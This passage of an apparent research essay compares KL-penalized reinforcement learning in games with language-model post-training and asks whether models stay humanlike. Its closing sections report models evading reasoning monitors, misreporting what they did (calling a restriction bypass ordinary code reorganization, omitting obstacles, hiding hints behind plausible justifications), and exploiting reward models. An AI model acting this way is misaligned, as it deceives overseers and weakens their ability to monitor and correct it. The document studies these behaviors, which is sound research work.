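When the imitation policy is weaker than the people it copies, an agent can improve a great deal and still play like a human. Adding search to Maia, a chess imitation policy, made it both stronger and more accurate at predicting human moves. In three-player Hanabi, the imitation policies in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* scored zero in 70.92% of games, usually because they lost all their lives. After penalized reinforcement learning, only 0.27% of games ended that way.

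Past that point, stronger agents start to predict human moves less accurately. In two-player Hanabi, search with a weaker penalty scored higher but matched fewer human moves. Chess has a similar trade-off above human level, where Stockfish's top move predicts elite players' moves less accurately than Maia-3 does.

Removing the penalty can then reduce both playing strength and similarity to human play, as it did in Hanabi. The effects in Diplomacy were similar but smaller. Jacob and colleagues found that search at lambda 0.001 scored about 5% more than unpenalized search against imitation agents and predicted human orders about 6% better. In a mixed pool of programs, the penalized search averaged 32.9% and the unpenalized search 31.3%, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors.

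Go is weak evidence for the objection. The strongest Go program in the table used no human data, and Silver and colleagues warn that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on performance, but AlphaGo Master trained without a penalty, so its loss to AlphaGo Zero doesn't show how much a penalty would have weakened it. For two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues proved that their penalized search approaches an equilibrium with an error proportional to lambda. A small enough penalty should therefore weaken play very little, although the proof doesn't cover errors in the value network.

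The penalty's effect on performance also depends on how good the anchor is. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how often driving agents placed among recorded drivers reached their goal without colliding or leaving the road. The unpenalized agent succeeded in 96.7% of scenes. A penalty toward an anchor trained on ten minutes of driving reduced this to 94.1%, while a 30-minute anchor gave 96.8% and a 30-hour anchor 97.6%. The ten-minute anchor did reduce collisions, so a penalty toward a poor model of people can make an agent worse at its task while helping it fit in with them.

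## How far the results from games apply to language models

Most language models learn in the same order as the first AlphaGo. They first learn to predict what people wrote, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them to earn more reward. Parts of the comparison are exact, including the formula for the best policy, but the two cases are much less alike in where the reward comes from and what it means to stay close to people.

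### Matching the terms

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In game terms, each token is an action, and the prompt plus the text so far is the position. Pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next in a huge collection of text. An imitation policy learns from the same cross-entropy objective, but it predicts players' moves instead of tokens.

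Developers usually fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers before reinforcement learning begins. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from an online course on post-training, gives the standard objective as the reward minus lambda times the KL divergence from the reference model. This is the penalized objective from games, with the reference model as the anchor and the score of a whole response as the value. The best policy therefore has the same form, with the probability of each response proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward / lambda).

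*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this formula as a Bayesian update. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each response, and the reward acts as evidence about which responses are good.

Two responses with the same reward therefore keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. If a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy is right more often but produces its various correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The penalty hardly limits the gain in accuracy. Lambert mentions a lambda of 0.05 in one current training program. If that applied to the whole response, each correct answer's probability would grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, relative to wrong ones. A model that had been right once in a million attempts should then be right more than 99% of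 the time. Training rarely gets that far, because the model has to produce a correct answer before an update can reinforce it.

The comparison is weaker for the anchor itself. In Diplomacy the anchor learned only from imitating people, but a language model's reference model has often also learned from text that other models wrote. Staying close to such a reference model therefore only partly keeps the trained model close to people. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes fine-tuning examples for logical reasoning that the developers generated synthetically and then filtered.

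Developers have also set the penalty in a way the game researchers did not. According to Lambert, the first paper to train language models on human feedback chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted lambda by up to 2% per update to reach it. This fixes how far the model may move rather than how heavily moving is penalized. Later developers mostly went back to a small constant lambda or dropped the penalty.

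### What each kind of training would predict

| Human data in training | Game examples | Prediction for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | AlphaGo Master, DNVI | Writing drifts from human text wherever that earns reward or costs nothing |
| Starting weights and a penalty | AlphaStar, Diplodocus-High | Single choices stay humanlike, but the range of strategies may narrow |
| A model of people as partner | BRBot, piKL3 | The model learns what works on the stand-in, which may seem odd to real people |
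| None | AlphaGo Zero, DORA | Any language it develops is a private code |

The evidence for the prediction about starting weights alone comes mainly from DNVI, since nobody published how humanlike AlphaGo Master's play was. That prediction is now the most relevant one for reasoning models and for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), because their developers have been dropping the penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a penalty nor a reference model. His team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe for an agent called TMax but lowered its reward, so the final version was trained without one.

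These developers instead limit the gap between the model being trained and the copy that generated its practice text, which may be slightly older or run on different software. GLM-5's training, for example, ignores any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the two versions. TStarBot-X was similarly penalized for departing from its own recent play. Such limits keep training stable, but many small steps can still take a model far from human text.

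No prominent language model corresponds to AlphaGo Zero, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero has a similar name. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025. The "Zero" means that reinforcement learning began without fine-tuning on example answers. The model had still been pretrained to predict an enormous amount of human text, so its starting point resembles that of AlphaGo Master or DNVI.

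A real language-model counterpart to AlphaGo Zero would start with random weights and learn only from whether its answers were right. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce any particular ten-token answer by chance once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go ends with a winner, however badly both sides play. StarCraft is closer to language in this respect, and AlphaStar made almost no progress without human data.

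### Will human data leave a lasting imprint?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that both did about equally well on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the model could do before. Many different policies can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the starting model, because the model trains on text it generated itself and training mostly reweights answers it was already somewhat likely to give.

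DNVI also learned from its own games, yet it drifted, perhaps because the other players kept changing along with it. A mathematics problem has the same answer throughout training. If the changes in the other players caused DNVI's drift, models that practice on fixed problems should stay closer to their starting point than models that negotiate with or compete against each other. This prediction is a guess based on one agent in one game. Shenfeld and colleagues' result is also relative, so a model can stay closer to its starting point than fine-tuning would have left it and still move a long way.

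The argument that language models will become less humanlike starts from AlphaGo Zero's success without human games. Applied to language, that success suggests that human text is a head start whose influence will fade as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. A training objective with no penalty for departing from humanlike behavior does not rule this out.

But the rules of Go decide who wins, and no program can get around them, so AlphaZero's strange moves had to be good ones, at least against the opponents it met. In a LessWrong discussion of *Planning in LLMs*, a commenter considers training a model that starts out producing gibberish, using another language model to rank its output. The commenter doubts that this would produce an equivalent of AlphaZero and expects that, at best, the model would end up exploiting its judge. BRBot is a better precedent for that outcome than AlphaZero,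 because its odd signaling suited an imitation policy better than it suited people.

People who expect judges to remain unreliable therefore have a reason to want the imprint to last. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a commenter doubts that people will ever give good feedback on tasks as complex as telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing data protects against optimizing for their errors. The opposing position is to capture more accurately what people care about and then optimize for it. The two sides disagree about how good feedback can become, a problem that Go and chess programs never faced.

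### Raters, correct answers and completed tasks

When human raters supply the feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The language model then trains against this imitation of human judgment, much as piKL3 trained with an imitation of human players. A response that the reward model scores highly may not please a person, and the results from games suggest that a penalty helps with this mismatch. The GLM-5 developers consider reward models that output a single score especially easy to exploit through superficial patterns.

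Tasks with checkable answers are more like winning at Go. The solution to an equation doesn't depend on who reads it, so separately trained models should converge on the same solutions. Lambert argues that rewards for correct answers are much harder to over-optimize than reward models, which is one reason developers need the penalty less. However, this argument is about correctness and is no reason to expect humanlike writing.

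If the reward depends only on the final answer, only the model has to be able to use the steps that lead to it. Similarly, when copies of a Hanabi agent play together, only the copies have to interpret their hints, and they can develop private codes. The results from games therefore suggest that a model's final answers would stay readable but its reasoning might not.

Rewarding a language model for completing long tasks, such as repairing software, is more like training AlphaStar, which needed human examples to find any workable strategy in StarCraft. Such examples also matter for fitting in with other people, but only if the task involves them.

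One model may go through all of this. GLM-5 is trained on reasoning with right-or-wrong rewards, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, where the reward combines rules, reward models and language models that write evaluations. In the conversation stage, the developers add expert human responses as examples of style, because they found that optimizing on model-written text alone tends to produce verbose and formulaic writing. The last stage trains the model to match its own earlier versions to recover lost abilities. Those versions had already been through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, so matching them does not return the model to its original imitation of people.

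### Self-play with a reference model

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, transfer penalized self-play to language models directly. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates which answer is better, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game. Each copy maximizes

chance of being preferred − lambda × distance from the reference model

where the distance may be the KL divergence in either direction, a mixture of both or another measure. The team proves that the penalized game has a single equilibrium and that an idealized version of the training converges to it. Bakhtin and colleagues had proved much the same for their penalized search in two-player zero-sum games. The RSPO proof builds on a different algorithm from game theory, magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference model acts as a magnet.

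The team started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against those of a fixed competitor. After a correction for answer length, the starting model won 17.1% of comparisons. Three rounds of unpenalized self-play raised this to 28.5%. When the team repeated that training for nine rounds, the win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third. The best penalized version reached 35.4% in three rounds. The gain over unpenalized self-play was also clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (43.7% against 38.8%) but small for Gemma-2B (51.8% against 50.5%).

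Penalized models also gave more varied answers. With a KL penalty in the usual direction, a measure of overlap between a model's answers to the same prompt fell from 0.747 to 0.691 over the three rounds, while without a penalty it rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.758. AlphaStar's penalty similarly made its strategies more varied.

The team suspects that unpenalized self-play gets worse because the model exploits errors in the preference model, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. If so, the penalty helps by limiting that exploitation, whereas in Diplomacy it helped agents fit in with people. The experiments don't test whether the writing became more humanlike, because the reference model was already a tuned assistant and AlpacaEval uses another language model as its judge.

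### Similar tokens, different plans

A model can agree with its reference model at almost every token and still behave differently. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At each position in the trained model's answers to competition mathematics problems, the team measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed. There was almost no difference at more than 83% of positions with a training method that had no KL penalty, and at over 98% with a more restrictive method. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

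Then the team swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers gradually recovered the gains from training. The reverse swap, with a similarly small number of tokens, brought performance down to the original level. The improvement therefore came from the few positions that had changed.

Much of the agreement elsewhere was at easy positions, comparable to obvious recaptures in chess. The original model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions, many of which held numerals and operators. Differences were larger on average near the beginning of a response, where a model often commits to an approach.

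Such a commitment adds only a little to the penalty. Suppose the reference model would take a certain approach once in 1,000 responses and the trained model always takes it. The divergence at that choice is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. After that choice, the reference model gives high probability to text that continues the approach, so the rest of the response may add almost no divergence. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the average is then less than 0.007 per token. At a lambda of 0.05, the penalty for the whole change is about 0.35, so training would still favor the change if it raised the reward by 1.

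Broad training data makes it easier for reinforcement learning to produce dishonest or reckless behavior. AlphaGo's imitation policy had learned one activity from strong players, while a pretrained language model can continue text by almost any kind of writer. If the reference model can already produce such behavior, reinforcement learning only has to make it more common.

### Situations that no human text covers

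An imitation policy can't be certain what a person would do in a situation unlike any in its data. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this uncertainty even if the people it learned from always behaved well. They analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could predict human actions. It gives more weight to shorter programs and discards those whose predictions fail. The argument runs as follows:

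1. Take a program that predicts people well, and add an instruction to switch to a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward once some unprecedented event occurs.
2. Until the event occurs, the program with the instruction makes the same predictions as the original, so no human data counts against it.
3. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the imitator still gives such programs about a millionth of the weight of the originals.
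4. After the event, an agent that follows the plan pays a total penalty of at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14, however long it continues.

More data helps only very slowly, because there is always some simple event that has never happened. An agent can also have a small KL divergence from an imitator that closely matches people, yet a large one from the people themselves. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

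Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Mixtral-8x7B with a penalty for departing from its original version. They report that the fine-tuned model exploited the fact that the original rarely gives simple behaviors a very low probability, with results that were bad but not catastrophic. They concede that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and a neural network may give a sudden switch in behavior a far lower probability than their ideal imitator does. The theorem mainly shows that accurate imitation plus a modest penalty does not rule out the failure. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute the ideal version.

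### Humanlike is not the same as humane

Playing like a person is harmless in a chess program, but acting like one can be harmful in a language model, because people also cheat, flatter and hide their mistakes. Cicero, which learned its messages from Diplomacy players, already had this problem. A test of humanlike play would count a well-timed lie in its favor. Behavior unlike a person's may also be harmless, as when a model writes a proof that no mathematician would have written.

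Cohen and colleagues assume only that people can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes in question, not that people are trustworthy in general. A penalty for departing from the reference model discourages misconduct only to the extent that the misconduct is unlikely under that model. If people often take a certain shortcut, a model that always takes it receives only a small penalty.

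## What reinforcement learning has done to humanlike behavior in language models

Researchers can test a language model much as they test a chess program, by showing it a situation that a person faced and checking how well it predicts what the person did. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, ran this test on 120 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which had only been pretrained, and the version its developer made from it through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. In games that lasted several rounds, the base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did in 213 of 235 comparisons.

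### Predicting people in repeated games

The test used 10,050 human decisions from four kinds of game:

- *Bargaining.* Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.
- *Persuasion.* Over 20 rounds, a seller sends a buyer messages about products of varying quality and profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good.
- *Negotiation.* A buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can walk away and deal with someone else.
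- *Repeated matrix games.* For ten rounds, players choose between two options with known payoffs. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, and in the other the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a person's decision, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, rather than having it play. If a model gave "accept" 0.6 and "reject" 0.2, with the rest going to irrelevant words, its predicted chance of acceptance was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. They counted a model as the better of a pair if its predictions correlated more strongly with what people did.

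| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The totals differ because Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model put too much probability on irrelevant words, as well as pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well. Making these limits stricter or looser did not change the overall result.

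The prompt format does not explain the gap. In the main test, each model received the format it expects, which is a conversation for post-trained models and plain text for base models. When both received the same format, whether plain text or conversation, the base models still won about five times as often as the post-trained models. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish or emotional person, did not help the post-trained models catch up either.

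The gap was also larger for bigger models. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

### Where post-training improves the predictions

The lower half of the table shows the opposite pattern. Post-trained models were better at predicting the first round of a game, before the players had any history with each other. They were also better on all 12 tested types of games that people played only once, and on choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent.

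Shapira and colleagues explain this by distinguishing normative behavior, what people should do according to a theory or a social norm, from descriptive behavior, what they actually do. In the games played once, people's choices correlated fairly well with the equilibrium (0.62). The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were (0.41 against 0.28), which also brought them closer to people. A short search improved Maia's predictions of chess moves for a similar reason, since strong players also look ahead.

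In repeated games, people bluff, hold grudges and return favors. Human raters tend to reward fair and cooperative answers, so training on their judgments makes bluffing and grudges rarer. If raters score retaliation below forgiveness by three times lambda, the formula for the best penalized policy implies that the odds of retaliation relative to forgiveness fall about 20-fold.

This explanation is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it directly, and they leave open which features of repeated play cause the gap. Overconfidence may cause part of the gap. If a post-trained model favored the same answer as its base model in every case but gave that answer nearly all the probability, its correlation with human decisions would usually fall. But overconfidence alone can't explain why post-trained models did better on lotteries and games played once.

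The people in these experiments were playing against language models, mostly without being told. The results therefore show how well models predict people's behavior in such games, and people may treat each other differently.

### Reinforcement learning is only part of post-training

The post-trained models had usually gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then preference training, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimization. The latter learns from pairs of better and worse answers without trial and error. The comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training.

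*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training reduced human-likeness across model families and for every training objective examined, including instruction tuning and reasoning. Instruction tuning usually starts with imitating example answers, so reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause. The largest losses were in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Giving a model information about a participant did not improve its predictions of that person.

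The same paper finds that newer base models are generally more humanlike than older ones, and that the gap between base and post-trained models has widened. The gap can widen without newer assistants being less humanlike than older ones. If base models rose from 60 to 70 on some scale and post-trained models stayed at 55, the gap would triple.

These two papers measure humanlike behavior directly, but only before and after post-training. Neither follows a model through training, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy when they measured how accurately DNVI and Diplodocus-High predicted human moves as self-play went on. Similar measurements for a language model would show whether humanlike behavior declines steadily during reinforcement learning, drops suddenly or changes little after fine-tuning.

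### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and mixed languages

The effect of reinforcement learning by itself is easier to see in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the team trained it on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and each response earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags.

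The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each of the 16 responses by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all use the right format, each correct response scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

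The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became much longer and included more checking and backtracking, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. This fits the expectation from Hanabi that text will drift when only the model has to use it.

The mixing still reflected the model's training data. DeepSeek's team attributes it to pretraining text mostly in those two languages. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied GRPO training in several languages and found that reasoning reverted to whichever language had dominated pretraining, which severely hurt performance in languages with little training data. In both cases, the model drifted toward languages it already knew well rather than toward a private code.

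Language mixing only suggests a loss of humanlike behavior, because bilingual people also switch languages and DeepSeek's team did not compare the model's reasoning with notes that people write while solving problems. In one of the most noticeable changes, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step, as people often do.

### The cost of readable reasoning

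DeepSeek's team wanted the responses of its next model, DeepSeek-R1, to be easier to read, so it collected correct responses from R1-Zero and had human annotators rewrite the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more responses in the same way, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning.

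During reinforcement learning, the developers added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. In a separate test, this reward slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages had therefore probably helped a little, or at least avoiding it used up some of the model's capacity to improve.

The team also published scores for the versions in between, in percent:

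| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on rewritten reasoning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
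| R1 | Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The finished R1 scored below R1-Zero on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It did slightly better on AIME and far better on AlpacaEval, which measures how much a judge likes the answers. These comparisons don't show that humanlike reasoning lowered the scores, because the versions differ in several ways at once. The team attributes the drop in Dev1 to the small number of fine-tuning examples. Only the separate test of the language reward isolates a loss from making the reasoning more humanlike, and that loss was small.

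R1's conversational tone is weak evidence that human behavior survived reinforcement learning, because the team added it deliberately. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The team made this change because users found reasoning in that style more engaging. They warn that the tone may lead people to trust the model too much, and that it reflects their design choices, not humanlike intelligence.

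### Does training only reweight what the base model can do?

If reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the base model's responses more common, the trained model's behavior should stay within what the base model could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports this view for mathematics and programming, finding that the base models could already generate the reasoning that appeared after training. The range of problems a model could solve also often narrowed as training continued. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Training a model on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

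Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 99% and lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 49.5%. But given 300 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 95% chance of solving the second, which the trained model would never solve.

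DeepSeek's team explains its own results similarly. It says that pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code let the base model generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. *Sparse but Critical* found that training left most token probabilities almost unchanged, which also fits this account.

But a model that stays within its base model's range may still not behave much like a human. At the lowest lambda in the three-move example, the regularized agent stayed within the human range but mostly chose a move that few people play.

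### Finding solutions close to the starting point

The KL divergence from the starting model is a better measure of how far the probabilities have moved. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. The models they trained with reinforcement learning stayed relatively close to their starting points, even without a KL penalty.

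Shenfeld and colleagues use a small network to illustrate why reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier behavior than supervised fine-tuning does. The network classifies images of handwritten digits as odd or even. It answers with a digit, and any digit that is odd or even to match the image counts as correct. Reinforcement learning lets the network keep whichever correct answers it already prefers. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on labels chosen from the acceptable ones, so it may have to change answers that were already right. When the researchers chose labels that kept the network as close as possible to its starting point, fine-tuning preserved even more than reinforcement learning did. So the advantage came from the answers the network learned, not from reinforcement learning itself.

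In that experiment, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot. For language models, it explained 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure as evidence across several kinds of training but does not give the 71% figure for language models.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less and made them forget less than fine-tuning did. But the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Some models moved further than others without forgetting more. The team estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, and noise may have weakened the correlation. Even so, distance from the starting model seems to be only a rough guide to how much a language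 model has forgotten.

Neither study measured humanlike behavior. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models could still answer general knowledge questions, follow instructions and write code. A model could keep all these abilities and still become worse at predicting what people do. Their language models had also already been post-trained before the experiments, so staying close to the starting point did not mean staying close to a base model.

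### Evidence from longer training

These findings may not hold for longer or differently organized training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models of 3 billion parameters on one narrow task at a time, and note that training large models with reinforcement learning until they stop improving is too expensive to do easily. DeepSeek's team trained R1-Zero, with 671 billion parameters, for 10,400 steps on a mixture of tasks. They write that over thousands of steps the policy "can diverge significantly" from where it started.

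*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) challenges the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base model's abilities. A curriculum sets which problems the model sees at each stage of training, usually moving from easier to harder ones. This could help because, if all 16 responses in a GRPO group are wrong and earn the same reward, none gets a positive score. After learning to solve easier problems, the model may solve some that were previously out of reach, and later updates can reinforce those successes.

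If this works over many stages, the final behavior could be very rare under the original base model even though each stage only reweighted what the model could do at the time. The same thing happens when AlphaGo Zero repeatedly imitates its own search.

### Weak penalties and moving reference models

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty, including in GLM-5's reasoning training and in the Kimi models. DeepSeek kept one for R1-Zero and R1, but it constrained the models very little.

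DeepSeek gave the penalty for diverging from the reference model a weight of 0.001. With fixed rewards, a one-point gain in reward could offset a divergence of up to 1,000. Always taking an approach that the reference model takes once in a million responses adds a divergence of only about 14. DeepSeek's method rescales rewards within each group, so 1,000 is a rough guide, but the penalty was clearly weak.

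The team also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, or about 25 times during R1-Zero's training, to give the model room to explore while keeping training stable. Like TStarBot-X's similar penalty, this slows the model's change without limiting how far it can eventually move from its starting point. A developer can therefore report using a KL penalty even though nothing keeps the finished model close to its original human data.

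The effect of removing the penalty on performance seems to depend on the reward. DeepSeek's team avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen language models exploit them during long training. For the same reason, they used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's last stage. Tang and colleagues found that a penalty helped when they trained against a learned preference model. Lambert sees less need for one when answers can be checked.

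None of these studies trained the same language model with and without a fixed penalty and then measured how well each version predicted people. The comparison between DNVI and Diplodocus-High was the equivalent experiment in Diplomacy, and a similar one with language models would be the best test of whether a penalty keeps them humanlike.

### Less informative reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers of the most capable models publish little about how they train them, but some of their safety reports describe changes in the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reports that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer was less able to detect what it was doing, including misconduct, from its reasoning or actions.

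OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the tests. In one kind, the testers change something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and a second model judges from Astra's reasoning whether the change affected its answer. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out evidence, and sometimes wrote almost no reasoning.

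In most tests, but not all, the gap closed when Astra wrote more. In one set of health questions, Astra changed its answers in response to a patient's opinion, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. In some programming tasks, it described a workaround as ordinary code reorganization, where Sol was more open about bypassing a restriction. However, observers who saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

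OpenAI's findings are about transparency and are only weak evidence of a change in humanlike behavior. People also skip steps that have become easy for them and find respectable reasons for choices they made on other grounds. Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so its shorter reasoning may partly reflect greater ability. The system card doesn't compare Astra's reasoning with people's, so it can't show that Astra became less humanlike.

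The strongest link to reinforcement learning is with controllability, a model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability, unlike that of previous models, "especially increases over the course of RL training". The cause is still under investigation. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the content of the reasoning directly.

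Astra and Sol also differ in design, which makes them hard to compare. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts worried that other companies would take the technique further, until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the new design did not cause the change in controllability, but it has not published an experiment that would let outsiders check this.

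### Later reports on written reasoning

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi relays OpenAI's findings that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Employees also leave out obstacles when they report on their work, so a change can make a model less trustworthy without making it less humanlike.

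Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made the violations look legitimate, but OpenAI has not explained the result or said how many records the comparison included.

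Exame also describes an earlier case of incomplete reasoning, an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. R1 usually left out the hint even though its reasoning had a conversational style that people had helped create, so reasoning that sounds human is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.
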